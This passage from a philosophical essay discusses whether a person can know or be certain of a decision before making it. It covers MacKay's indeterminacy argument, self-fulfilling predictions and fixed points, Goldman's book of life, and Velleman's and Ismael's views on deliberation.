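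He denies that the smoker's decision to quit gives her practical knowledge that she will succeed. Someone who has worked through a long calculation can no longer claim to know the result if an equally good mathematician gets a different one, and he thinks the statistics similarly undermine the smoker's knowledge. His own solution starts from the fact that quitting is up to her, meaning that she will fail only if she stops trying. He holds that when something is up to us in this sense, practical reasons can make it rational to believe that we will do it. She may therefore rationally believe that she will quit, even though her doctor should doubt it. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) defends the same view of promises.

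If Marušić is right, a chooser may reject a well-supported forecast that onlookers ought to accept. This would support the weaker reading of the claim, that she need not believe the forecast, but not the stronger reading, that she can't. His argument also assumes that a serious decision requires believing one will carry it out, and Levy's example of the forgetful cyclist gives some reason to doubt that.

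White reports that Marušić, in a later book, charges more directly that people who consult the evidence about something that is up to them are evading a decision. White answers with the example of a woman who would like to ring her mother on Mother's Day but sends an email instead, because she has good reason to expect that she herself would say something cruel. She could have been kind throughout the call, and she doesn't deny that any cruel words would have been her own responsibility. She denies only that she can settle the matter *now*, because she suspects that she would abandon any resolution to be kind. White's answer seems right. Schwenkler and Bierson add that we weigh such facts about other people all the time. Someone who is offered a job as a firefighter should take into account that she is more likely than other candidates to lose her nerve, just as she would if she were doing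 the hiring. Hieronymi also thinks that evidence of one's own weakness can support a forecast, though she admits that she may still have to answer Marušić's problem as a result.

Some ways of using a forecast are plainly bad. White imagines a man who has come into money and says that he will probably gamble it away at the track. The man agrees that saving it would be better, but insists that he is only predicting. He talks as if the forecast left him nothing to decide. Pierre, in White's other example, knows that he is deciding. A friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when doing so will improve his standing with the popular crowd.

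To explain why the daughter may act on her forecast when Pierre may not act on his, White compares the best course of action, a second-best one, and the worst, which is what happens if the person aims for the best and doesn't follow through. For Pierre these are keeping the secret for good, telling it now for some benefit, and telling it later for none. Popularity favours telling now over telling later, but it equally favours telling now over never telling, and in that second comparison loyalty has already outweighed it. White holds that such a reason can't help justify the second-best course. The daughter's reason can, because the wish to spare her mother's feelings favours an email over a cruel call but not over a kind one. So can the reason of a different Pierre, who tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do much more damage.

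Schwenkler and Bierson think that White's rule excludes too much. Suppose a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you train for and finish a marathon. You doubt that you would do the training, and registering would mean queuing during your child's piano recital. White's rule implies that the recital can't count at all in favour of declining, because it also favours declining over the best course, in which you finish the race. That is hard to believe. On their own view, Pierre's duty to his friend works more like a rule of chess than like a bad outcome to be avoided. Just as a chess player doesn't weigh the benefits of an illegal move, Pierre shouldn't weigh popularity against a betrayal, whatever he expects to do next month. Hieronymi also finds the fault in Pierre's reasons, because Pierre plans around a bad future decision by acting on the same kind of reasons that would make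 it bad.

None of them objects to Pierre's *believing* that he will betray his friend. They disagree about what the belief entitles him to do, so the cases of Pierre and Procrastinate don't support the idea that a chooser must lack such beliefs.

### Knowing and deliberating in turns

Suppose Hieronymi is wrong, and nobody can weigh up a job while thinking "I am going to accept it". Ada may still be able to know the outcome and deliberate. Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, points out that a person can know something without having it in mind. Ada knows her telephone number all morning, though she thinks of it only when somebody asks. If she learns from a reliable forecast that she will accept the job, she will stop deliberating while she thinks about the forecast. Her mind may then wander, and she may later resume weighing the salary and the train journey. Fink, who rejects MacKay's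 argument, admits that this would be a strange way to think, but he finds no contradiction in it.

Kapitan describes a similar case. At ten in the morning Mr Hawkins, a busy father, decides to take his son bowling at three, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2:45. At 2:44 he has temporarily forgotten this and starts deliberating whether to play golf or go bowling. He readily accepts the reminder, which shows that he hasn't dropped his earlier decision. But his belief that he will go bowling came from that decision, so it isn't foreknowledge in the sense at issue. Fink's case threatens the claim more seriously because Ada's belief comes from a forecast.

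We ordinarily say that people remain certain of things they aren't thinking about, so the defender could restrict the claim to certainty that the chooser has in mind. To see the drawback, suppose that the envelope program stores "left" in a file that it consults when planning later steps but not when adding up the cheques. Some parts of the program then use "left" as the settled output while another part is still calculating it, and whether the whole program is certain seems to depend partly on how we use the word "certain". The restricted claim is easier to defend, but it would allow Ada to learn her decision at ten and know it until noon, as long as she didn't think of it while deliberating.

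A chooser that knew everything and never lost sight of any of it could not take turns like this. Kapitan notes that on his account an omniscient being can't deliberate or choose, and perhaps can't even intend, which matters to anyone who thinks a perfect creator must be able to. Philosophers of religion were already arguing about this in the 1970s, when Richard La Croix defended the view that a chooser must be ignorant of what it will choose and Philip Quinn opposed it. Hieronymi's distinction may not help Quinn, even though it suggests that God could be certain of creating a world and also certain that its existence depended on God's decision. The woman in the adoption case is undecided because she trusts the forecast before she appreciates the reasons behind it. An omniscient being would presumably appreciate every reason from the start, so it would never have the forecast without the decision,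 though it might still act for excellent reasons.

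## MacKay's argument that a prediction can bind onlookers but not the chooser

Marušić holds that the smoker may reject a forecast that her doctor ought to accept, because quitting is up to her. Donald MacKay drew a similar distinction between the chooser and everyone else, but he based it on how a brain stores beliefs, and his chooser need not have decided anything yet. The best-known statement of his argument is "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (*Mind*, 1960). He returned to the argument in his 1967 Eddington Lecture and was still defending it in the 1980s.

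MacKay was attacking what he called the stock argument against free choice, which Norman (2004) quotes him summarizing in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*. According to this argument, if physical causes wholly determine what happens in my brain, and someone could infer my decisions from my brain, then a fully informed observer could know what I will choose before I choose it. My impression of being free would then be an illusion, due to my ignorance of the facts. Many defenders of freedom reply that the brain is not deterministic, often because atomic events are unpredictable. MacKay doubted that anyone would ever predict a brain with more than statistical success, but he disliked this reply because he thought random events in the brain would make people less responsible for their choices. So he granted a fully mechanical brain and an observer who can predict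 from it, but denied it followed that the chooser's impression of freedom is due to ignorance.

MacKay had presented the underlying puzzle in about 1952 to the Ratio Club, a group of scientists in London that included Alan Turing. He imagined a "cerebroscope", an instrument that reports a person's brain activity, and asked what would happen if someone used it to read about her own beliefs. If she believed the report, it would have to add that she believed it, then that she believed the addition, and so on. He liked to compare this to the howl of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker.

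### Two descriptions of Ada's brain

Suppose that at ten o'clock Ada's friend has a complete record of her brain and all the laws he needs to calculate what it will do next. MacKay assumes that Ada's beliefs can't change without some change in her brain. The friend writes a description of her brain and hands it to her.

Whether Ada can believe the description without making it inaccurate depends on which part of her brain the friend has described. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), a lecture on science and Christian belief, MacKay starts with the part that deals with metabolism. Ada can believe a description of that part without affecting its accuracy. If the sheet describes the part that controls her breathing, the excitement of reading it may change how fast she breathes, but the friend can work out this effect beforehand and write down how fast she will be breathing after she reads it. If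 the friend instead describes the part that will store her belief in the description, and records it as it is before she reads, believing the sheet will change that part and make the sheet out of date.

The friend might try to adjust this description too, as he did for her breathing. In the lecture MacKay says flatly that he can't, because her brain would already have to be in the state that the description is going to produce. This reason seems inadequate, since the friend could try to describe her brain as it will be after she has read the sheet. Whether he can always find such a description is a mathematical question, and MacKay has a better argument that doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose the friend finds a description that will be correct if Ada believes it. It describes a brain that contains a belief in that description, so if Ada reads it and isn't convinced, the description is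 false.

| Description the friend offers Ada | If she believes it | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated for an Ada who does not believe it | False | Correct |
| Adjusted for an Ada who believes it | Correct | False |

MacKay agrees that Ada would be right to believe the adjusted description. But she also would not be mistaken to reject it, because rejecting it would make it false. The friend can't fix this by writing another description, because a complete description has to include whether Ada believes it, so it can't be correct in both columns.

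This is why MacKay says that no such description has a claim to Ada's unconditional assent. In a note to *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he defines a claim as having a right to someone's unconditional assent if accepting the theory and data behind it logically commits her to the claim. In his example, anyone who accepts celestial mechanics and the astronomers' observations must accept the eclipse date that follows from them. MacKay adds that the theory and data need not have any such claim on us themselves. "Unconditional" means only that the claim is equally sound whether or not the person assents to it. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, quotes a test that MacKay gave later, by which a claim binds a person only if he would be correct to believe it and incorrect to disbelieve it.

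The date of the eclipse passes this test for everybody. The friend's original description of Ada's brain passes it for him but not for Ada, even if she accepts all his data and physics.

### Whether Ada is missing a truth

MacKay calls Ada's choice logically indeterminate for her until she makes it, and he insists that this is not a kind of ignorance. Ada is ignorant of the train times if there is a timetable she would be right to believe but hasn't seen, and her friend could fix that by showing it to her. He can't do the same with a complete description of her brain as she chooses, because no such description exists that she would be right to believe and wrong to reject. MacKay concludes that she isn't missing anything. She would be right to believe that she has a decision to make, that nobody will make it unless she does, and that she will be responsible for how she makes it.

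Unlike Ada's own beliefs, the onlookers' beliefs don't affect her brain, as long as they keep them to themselves. An onlooker who had the friend's data and still doubted that she would accept would be mistaken. At one o'clock Ada can read the sheet and agree that it was right.

In the discussion of MacKay's lecture, Major C. W. Hume asked about an observer who lies. The observer calculates that if he tells a man "You will choose porridge", the man will choose prunes out of cussedness. So he tells the man "porridge" and privately writes down "prunes". MacKay replied that the observer can't claim the man ought to believe him, and that the private prediction would lose its validity if he offered it to the man. An observer can therefore influence a choice and still predict it, provided he keeps the final prediction secret.

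Ada's friend loses this advantage if he gets into a real conversation with her. In *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985), MacKay points out that two people in dialogue each form a picture of what the other is thinking. A complete description of Ada would then have to include her picture of her friend's thoughts, which depends partly on what he thinks. No complete account of what the pair will do next could bind either of them, though it could bind a third person listening unnoticed.

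MacKay's claim that Ada isn't ignorant depends on a principle he states in the 1960 lecture, that "the truth" is something anyone would be right to believe. Since Ada would be wrong to believe the friend's unadjusted description, MacKay calls it "valid" for onlookers but not true. He compares this to Einstein's relativity.

C. J. F. Williams objected nine months after the *Mind* article. A man can't consistently believe "I am mistaken in thinking that the train leaves at nine", yet someone else can truly say that he is mistaken, and it is then true for everybody. Sorensen's treatment of Moore's sentence about the rain supports the same point. Something Ada would be wrong to believe may still be true, because her believing it may be what would make it false. MacKay answered that the man who is wrong about the train can later see that he made an error, whereas Ada made no error in not believing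 the description. That difference is real, but it concerns whether Ada is at fault and gives us no reason to say that truth varies from person to person.

J. W. N. Watkins accepted MacKay's conclusion about free choice but wanted to get rid of the relativity. In 1971 he proposed building the conditions into the prediction. Instead of "Ada will accept", the friend should say something like "Ada will accept, provided that nobody interferes by telling her so". Everyone, including Ada, can believe this. If someone does tell her, the condition fails and the prediction no longer applies, but it hasn't become false.

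MacKay replied in the same year that this conditional understates the onlookers' position, because they have a definite prediction that they ought to accept. He said that no matter how many conditions we add, we won't find a version whose truth is settled for the chooser before he makes up his mind. But he also conceded, importantly in Coghill's view, that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers have a correct prediction of his choice, and would be deluding himself if he thought he could falsify their secret predictions.

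This concession makes it very hard to maintain that Ada is missing nothing, because she can know that there is a correct prediction of her choice, that her friend has it and that she doesn't. Fink, who finds Watkins's reading convincing, concludes that if there are objectively true predictions about a chooser, her lack of them is ignorance. In his view there is no logical indeterminacy, only the chooser's ignorance, from her own point of view, of how she will decide.

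Williams, Watkins and Fink seem to be right that Ada's choice is not indeterminate in MacKay's sense. But Watkins's conditional doesn't give Ada a prediction that binds her. If she believes the conditional and knows that nobody has told her anything, she might infer that she will accept. Working this out for herself could change her choice if hearing it from her friend could, since she would believe the same prediction either way. The condition therefore has to exclude her inferring the prediction as well as her being told it. Once she has inferred it, the condition no longer holds, and she is no longer entitled to her conclusion. Her friend can draw the same conclusion without breaking the condition.

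Other critics whom MacKay answered in 1971 and 1973 did less damage to his argument. I. J. Good connected free will with speed of computation, but MacKay had granted his observer unlimited powers of calculation, so a faster computer would make no difference. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans discussed the same paradox in *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (1970). As Rummens and Cuypers (2010) explain, they argued that any part of a deterministic universe is limited in what it can predict, because in some situations its prediction is bound to defeat itself. This supports MacKay's point that a prediction can fail once its subject receives it. But an argument about any part of the universe would cover machines as well as people, which suggests that the point has little to do with freedom or with being a person. MacKay had already discussed machines when Hume asked him whether a computer program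 could reproduce the situation. He said that it could reproduce the logic, but that a computer handles only the tokens of beliefs, so nothing is true or false *for* it. By 1985 he thought it an open question whether an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person.

### From brain descriptions to "Ada will accept"

So far the argument has concerned descriptions detailed enough to include whether Ada believes them. At ten o'clock her friend predicted only that she will accept the job, which leaves out what she believes. Suppose the job is so much better than her present one that she would take it whatever anyone told her. "Ada will accept" is then correct whether or not she believes it, so by MacKay's own test it has a claim to her unconditional assent.

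Coghill imagines an observer who examines his brain just before a hotel breakfast and predicts that he will have the full English without beans. If the observer told him so, he would believe it and be right. Coghill uses this to show that someone can believe a correct prediction of his own choice. The example also seems to show that he would be wrong to disbelieve the prediction, because if he would never have beans with a full English, he would leave them off even if he laughed at it.

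MacKay applied his argument to predictions of actions in an early article, *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, which considers someone about to choose between porridge and prunes. He says that no observer could offer her an infallible prediction, because reading it would change the brain state from which he calculated it. If the observer adjusts the prediction to allow for this effect, he must also allow for the effect of the adjustment, and so on forever. MacKay credits the basic point to Karl Popper. He concludes that a prediction of a voluntary action, once offered, is merely an invitation to choose.

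This shows that the friend's original calculation no longer supports his prediction once Ada has read it, but the prediction may still be true, and he may be able to support it in another way. He has only two messages to consider, "You will accept" and "You will refuse". For each, he can work out what Ada would do if she believed it and if she didn't. None of these calculations depends on the result of another. If she would accept in all four cases, he can safely tell her that she will accept.

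Williams had noticed that the difficulty comes from where the observer gets his data. He imagined a super-astrologer in a world where the stars determine what people do. Telling Ada her horoscope would change her brain but not the stars, so the astrologer's data would be as good as before.

MacKay allowed some exceptions. In a passage that Coghill quotes, he says that someone may have as much reason as an onlooker, or almost as much, to accept a description of her own brain if it is vague enough, concerns a time far enough in the future, or is sufficiently unrelated to the parts of her brain that believing it would affect. "Ada will accept" is vague as a description of her brain, since countless brain states would lead to her accepting.

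MacKay might reply that if Ada would accept no matter what she believed about the prediction, her acceptance isn't voluntary. In the early article he counts an action as involuntary if someone could offer us a prediction of it that we had no power to help or hinder, and his example is a sneeze that has gone too far to stop. But Ada's acceptance, unlike a sneeze, depends on what she thinks of the work and the salary, even though it doesn't depend on what she thinks of the prediction. People with very good reasons for what they are doing often ignore forecasts about themselves, and it would be strange if only people inclined to follow or defy such forecasts could act voluntarily.

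MacKay has a better reply if he relies on the word "inevitable". He defines a choice as free if there is no specification of its outcome that the chooser, if he knew it, would be correct to accept as inevitable and would be unable to falsify. Ada can falsify "Ada will accept" in the ordinary sense that she would refuse if she decided to. Rummens and Cuypers, who think the debate of the 1960s and 1970s ended without a clear result, similarly conjecture that even in a deterministic universe people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions revealed to them. If so, Ada could be right to believe the prediction but wrong to think it inevitable.

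This may preserve her freedom, but it doesn't support the claim that choosers can't be certain of their decisions. Hieronymi uses much the same distinction, between certain and impervious outcomes, to argue that they can be certain.

In a 1978 exchange with MacKay, William Hasker found another weakness. He suggested that the observer could predict both what Ada will do and that she will believe the prediction. If her brain is deterministic, she can't then disbelieve it. MacKay answered that what matters is whether the prediction would be false if she disbelieved it, not whether she can in practice disbelieve it. Hasker replied that on this standard it is a tautology that no prediction of the kind MacKay had in mind could bind her, and we can't learn from a tautology that anyone is free.

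For complete descriptions, Hasker seems to be right. If Ada were looking out of a train window with nothing to decide, a complete description of her beliefs would fail MacKay's test in the same way. So the part of his argument that is beyond dispute applies even when there is no choice to make. For choices, his argument holds only when believing the prediction might change what the chooser does. If Ada is contrary and would refuse if convinced that she was going to accept, her friend's prediction doesn't bind her. Even then, MacKay has shown only that the prediction can't give her foreknowledge. She could be certain at ten that she will accept, and then refuse at noon because of that certainty.

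The envelope program shows the same contrast. If it copies the entire contents of its memory into its memory, the contents change and the copy is out of date. But if it only enters "left" in its record of settled matters and carries on adding, it will print "left", just as it would have without the entry. In whatever sense a program's entry can be correct or mistaken, "left" would be correct and "right" would be mistaken.

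### Coghill's charge of a fallacy

Coghill thinks MacKay's argument also contains a mistake in logic. Let B be the complete state of Ada's brain at ten and A her acceptance. If her brain is deterministic, it is necessary that *if B, then A*. It doesn't follow that if B is true, A is necessary, and inferring this is known as the modal fallacy. In the same way, it is necessary that if Ada is a widow, she once had a husband, but it doesn't follow that if she is a widow, she had to marry.

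MacKay says that the outcome is inevitable for the onlookers but not for Ada. Coghill replies that the onlookers are entitled to claim only that the connection between B and A is necessary, and that Ada must accept this connection too. Nobody is entitled to say that A is necessary in itself. So if "inevitable" means "necessary", MacKay's contrast between Ada and the onlookers disappears.

This is a fair criticism of MacKay's talk of inevitability, but it does much less harm to his claim about unconditional assent. Coghill takes "unconditional" to mean true in every possible world, and objects that even the time of sunset isn't unconditional, because it depends on where one is. MacKay had already allowed for this in his 1970 note by requiring assent only from those who accept the theory and the data. The friend accepts that B leads to A and that Ada's brain is in state B, so he must accept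 A. Ada also accepts that B leads to A, but she can't come to believe that her brain is in state B without putting it into another state. The contrast between them survives because it depends on whether each can accept that Ada's brain is in state B, not on whether A is necessary.

Coghill's proposed repair also starts from the fact that Ada can't correctly believe that she is in state B. He compares two possible worlds. In one, the friend doesn't tell Ada, and only the friend knows that she is in state B. It follows that she will accept, and Coghill holds that the prediction then has a claim on everyone, including Ada. In the other world, the friend tells her, so she isn't in state B and we can no longer deduce that she will accept. Coghill concludes that in this world she may accept or refuse, and that her future is open.

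The last step doesn't work. If rain always stops the match, dry weather doesn't show that the match may go ahead, because the pitch may be frozen. Telling Ada about B puts her brain into a different state, but in a deterministic world that state settles what she will do just as firmly as B did. Under the repair, the prediction also binds Ada as well as the onlookers when the friend stays silent, so MacKay loses his contrast in the case where he most wanted it. If the friend speaks, he can still work out what Ada will do after hearing him, as long as he doesn't tell her that too.

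## Predictions that allow for their own effect on the chooser

If the friend can work out what Ada will do after hearing him, he can look for a prediction that will still be true once she has heard it. A prediction is stable if it comes true when the chooser hears and believes it.

The friend can write Ada's response as a function f, where p is the prediction he announces and f(p) is what she does if she believes it. A stable prediction is a fixed point of f, meaning that f(p) = p. If he can announce only "accept" or "refuse", Ada can respond in four ways: she accepts either way, refuses either way, does what he predicts, or does the opposite. A chooser who does the same thing either way is stubborn, and the table shows one who always accepts.

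| Chooser | Believes she will accept | Believes she will refuse | Stable predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Accepts | Accepts | "Accept" |
| Compliant | Accepts | Refuses | Both |
| Contrary | Refuses | Accepts | None |

A friend who tells Ada his prediction will always be right if she complies with it and always wrong if she defies it. People can have good reasons to defy a prediction, including their own. Oldenquist's *Self-Prediction* (1967) describes a man, Jones, who predicts that he will take the easy way out of a difficulty, as usual, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better.

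A prediction's stability doesn't mean that Ada ought to believe it. MacKay's reply to adjusted predictions still applies, because Ada makes no mistake in rejecting a prediction if her rejection would make it false.

Oldenquist's regress, in which Ada must keep checking the effects of her own predictions, is easier to answer. Since f(p) already includes the effect of believing p, a solution to f(p) = p needs no further correction for that effect. But the equation assumes that Ada reacts only to p. If she would also react to learning how her friend calculated p, f must take his whole message as input, including the explanation, and a stable message may be harder to find.

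### Announcing a probability

In the 1950s, some social scientists doubted that anyone could publish a correct forecast of what people would do after reading it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, argued that such a forecast was possible in principle. Grunberg and Modigliani studied a market in which the price depends on suppliers' expectations, which in turn depend on the published forecast (Palacio-Vera 2023, *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*). Simon studied election polls, which may move voters towards the leading party (the bandwagon effect) or towards a trailing one (the underdog effect). Researchers disagree about how strong each effect is (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*).

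A hypothetical candidate would win 54 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every percentage point above 50 that a published forecast gives her, she loses a fifth of a point to sympathy for her opponent. A forecast of 54 per cent would be slightly wrong, because it would reduce her share to 53.2 per cent. A forecast of 53⅓ per cent would be exactly right, because it would reduce her share by two thirds of a point. If she instead gained a fifth of a point for every point above 50, the correct forecast would be 55 per cent.

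Let p be the announced probability that Ada will accept, and f(p) the probability that she will accept if she believes the announcement. Suppose f is continuous, which means roughly that its graph has no jumps. When the friend announces 0, the resulting probability can't be lower than 0, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal line where f(p) = p. When he announces 1, the resulting probability can't be higher than 1, so the graph ends on or below that line. Because the graph has no jumps, it must meet the line somewhere, and wherever it does, the announcement is stable. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

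Ada may dislike being taken for granted, so the surer her friend sounds that she will accept, the less likely she is to accept. Suppose that when he announces a probability p that she will accept, her actual probability of accepting becomes f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. The prediction is stable when the two probabilities are equal. Setting p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625. Neither certain prediction is stable, because announcing that she is certain to accept (p = 1) makes the probability 0.3, and announcing that she is certain to refuse (p = 0) makes it 0.9.

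With this f, even Oldenquist's endless series of corrections leads to the right answer. If the friend starts with 1 and keeps replacing his forecast with the probability it would produce, he gets 0.3, 0.72, 0.468, 0.6192 and so on, each time closer to 0.5625. This doesn't always work, because if f(p) = 1 − p, a friend who starts with 1 will alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although 0.5 is stable and he could have found it by solving p = 1 − p.

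Under the claim about choosers, Ada can believe that she has a 56 per cent chance of accepting. Like MacKay's argument, the example counts against foreknowledge but not against certainty. It also depends on her temperament, because if her friend's confidence encouraged her, so that f(p) = 0.4 + 0.6p, the stable value would be exactly 1.

A more serious difficulty is that Ada is only one person. If her brain is deterministic, each announcement leads her either to accept or to refuse, so f(p) is always 1 or 0. Suppose she would accept on hearing any probability below 0.6 and refuse on hearing 0.6 or higher. The graph then jumps across the diagonal without touching it, so no announcement is stable. A formula like 0.9 − 0.6p makes sense if there is some chance in her brain, or if the friend knows only how a large group of people like her respond. About 56 in every hundred of that group would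 accept on hearing the stable prediction. Reflective oracles, a mathematical device for programs that predict themselves, handle such jumps by giving random answers. Each voter also makes an all-or-nothing choice, but in a large electorate one voter's switch hardly matters unless many others switch at the same point.

Even if a stable prediction exists, forecasters may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Continuity isn't guaranteed in economics either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

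Palacio-Vera's own model includes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can be possible even when a correct private one isn't. Similarly, if Ada is compliant, her friend may not know what she would do if he said nothing, yet whatever he announces will come true, so his success doesn't show that he understands her.

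### A book about its reader

The best-known story about a man reading predictions of his own actions comes from Alvin Goldman's *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968). In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012), Goldman finds a library book with his name as its title. Its account of his childhood matches his memory. The entry for 2:36 that afternoon describes him taking the book off the shelf, and the entry for 3:03, the current time, describes him reading it.

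He decides to prove the book wrong. An entry for eighteen minutes later reads "He is reading this sentence", so he only has to avoid reading it then. He closes the book, then goes back to a safe passage about his childhood and becomes absorbed in memories. When he next notices the time, it is 3:21. He thinks the entry was for 3:19, so he believes he has already proved the book wrong. He looks for the page to make sure and reads "He is reading this sentence", which is the entry for 3:21.

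Goldman fails because he misremembers a time, as anyone might, not because something forces him to fail. The story shows that a person could have a correct account of his own future actions in his hands, and even try to falsify it, without contradiction. The book also avoids the problem MacKay raised about complete descriptions of a brain. It describes a life in ordinary sentences, and its only mention of itself is "He is reading me", so it needn't contain a copy of its own text. Goldman concludes that since this imagined world is determined and looks so much like ours, ours may be determined too.

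In mathematical terms, the book is a fixed point, a text that comes true of a man who reads it. The story shows that such a text could exist for some readers, but not for every reader. In Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a less absent-minded reader, Fred Schmidlap, looks up which socks he is going to wear and puts on the other pair, so no book he reads beforehand can correctly predict his socks.

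The library scene also doesn't show someone who is certain of a decision he has yet to make. At 3:03 Goldman doesn't believe the entry for 3:21, and at 3:21 he reads the sentence by accident. To test the claim, we would need an entry such as "At noon, having weighed the salary and the train journey, Ada decides to accept", and a reader who believed it. If Ada is stubborn in the sense of the table, such an entry could be true, and she could believe it after finding a few hundred earlier entries correct. She would then be in the same position as someone whose friend has never been wrong about her.

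### Several predictions, each of which would come true

A compliant chooser could truthfully predict either of two incompatible things. In "Epistemic Freedom" (1989), David Velleman argued that our sense of freedom amounts to this. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's distinction between causal and epistemic openness. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't fix it. It is epistemically open if they don't fix how we must describe it to describe it correctly. Velleman thinks our future is epistemically open and that we mistake this for causal openness.

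Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this idea with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some desire to do each. According to Velleman, she also has a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what she is doing as she begins to do it. If she comes to believe that she will stay up, this desire gives her an extra motive to stay up, which may be enough to make her do so. Believing that she will go to bed would likewise give her an extra motive to go to bed. Each belief would make itself true, and Velleman holds that when Tamsin forms one of them, knowing this, her belief *is* her decision.

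Her evidence might still prove which of the two she will do. Velleman compares her to a doctor whose nurse takes a patient wherever the doctor says the nurse will. The doctor's total evidence, including evidence about himself, may prove that he will say "the operating theatre" and that the nurse will take the patient there. But part of that evidence shows that if he said something else, he would be right about that too. An onlooker with the same evidence has to believe that the patient is going to the theatre, but Velleman thinks the doctor doesn't have to.

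Velleman gets the kind of contrast between choosers and onlookers that MacKay wanted, without needing a complete description of a brain. Like Marušić's argument about the smoker, Velleman's account supports only the weaker reading of the claim, that a chooser need not believe a prediction of her decision. Fernandes stresses that on this account, Tamsin may reasonably believe a reliable report that she will go to bed and still deliberate about whether to go. Velleman himself argues against the view that a chooser must be ignorant of what she will choose.

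On Velleman's account, if Ada wants the job so much that she would take it whatever she believed, only one prediction would come true, so she has no epistemic freedom. Fernandes notes that Velleman accepts that we therefore can't decide to do things we are already strongly motivated to do. But people with overwhelming reasons for a choice do seem to make it, often very quickly.

The more common objection is that Velleman confuses the time before Tamsin believes she will stay up with the time after. Her belief is good evidence that she will stay up, but she doesn't have that evidence until she believes it. Fernandes illustrates the point with Tamsin's son Carlo, who knows from past Christmases that he gets whatever he expects, because his mother finds out what it is and buys it. It would still be wishful thinking for Carlo to start believing that he will get a toy bear. A 1992 review of Velleman's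 book *Practical Reflection* in *The Philosophical Review* contains a similar objection about ordering lunch. A customer who tells the waiter "I'll have the salad" is both giving an instruction and making a prediction, and the prediction is justified only because of the instruction.

This objection seems right about justification. (Some philosophers think the same evidence can permit more than one attitude, and *The Case for Epistemic Options* (Jackson, 2026) argues that such cases are fairly common.) But a modest part of Velleman's view still holds. If Tamsin knows that either belief would come true, that gives her no reason to adopt one over the other. She has to choose between them on other grounds, most obviously her tiredness and how good the book is.

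In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) develops a theory of beliefs that make themselves true. He agrees that if a person would be right whatever she believed, that alone gives her no reason to believe rather than disbelieve. He also denies that she may believe something because the belief would be useful. He argues that she can instead consider whether it would be good for the thing itself to be true, and so settle whether it is true by deciding whether to make it true. On this view, a believer who sees that the outcome depends on her belief is already in the position of someone making a decision.

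### Interference

The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael reaches a similar view of decisions by a different argument. In the third part of *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), she considers a predictor that is part of the world it predicts and displays its answers in an output channel. If the predictor is asked whether the next answer in the channel will be "no", it cannot answer correctly, because displaying "no" makes "yes" the correct answer and displaying "yes" makes "no" the correct answer. Ismael calls this negative interference, because giving the answer makes it false. If the predictor is instead asked what the next answer in the channel will be, whatever it displays will be correct. This is positive interference, and since no answer can be false, the predictor is free to choose the one whose effects it prefers.

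Ismael suggests that "What will I decide?" is a question of this second sort for the person deciding. Other people may find it hard to answer, but the chooser can't get it wrong, because her answer is her decision. This also explains why she can't just wait to find out, since if she never decides, there will be nothing to find out. Unlike Velleman's account, Ismael's doesn't need a desire for self-knowledge to make the chooser's belief come true. If Ada decided to accept and then forgot to ring the firm, it would still be true that she had decided to accept.

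The physicist Carlo Rovelli thinks the paradoxical question is a distraction, because a program told to print "no" if it prints "yes" has contradictory instructions. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, he argues that what matters is the ordinary fact that a deliberator's picture of the future helps produce that future. A deterministic chess computer explores many continuations before it moves, and for Rovelli its future is open in the literal sense that its representation of the game contains those alternatives.

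If every causal route to an event passes through your prediction of it, information about earlier causes can't settle for you in advance whether it will happen. Ismael infers from this that people can't have stable beliefs about their future until they have made their choices. Whether this follows depends on what counts as the prediction. If it is the decision itself, every route to Ada's acceptance does pass through it, but this shows only that she can't have decided before she decides. If it is a belief she gets from her friend at ten o'clock, some routes may bypass it. A stubborn Ada would accept because of the work and the salary, even if her friend had said nothing. Her belief doesn't interfere with the decision it predicts, so it can be stable at ten.

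### Foreknowledge or a way of deciding

When Ada adopts a prediction that makes itself true, has she found out what she will do or has she decided? Anscombe's test gives a good first answer. If Ada settles on "I will accept" because of the work and the shorter train ride, she has decided, and her certainty is practical knowledge. Hieronymi thinks this certainty needn't rest on evidence that Ada usually does what she decides to do. Following an idea of Tyler Burge's, Hieronymi holds that we are entitled to rely on our own agency until something shows that we shouldn't, so we can justifiably go straight from reasons for acting to a view of the future in which we act.

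But Ada might adopt the same prediction because her friend tells her so. Fernandes raises a case like this as a problem for Velleman, in which Tamsin's partner tells her she will go to bed, she trusts him, and her belief then leads her to go. She formed the belief on evidence, yet it makes itself true just as a decision would.

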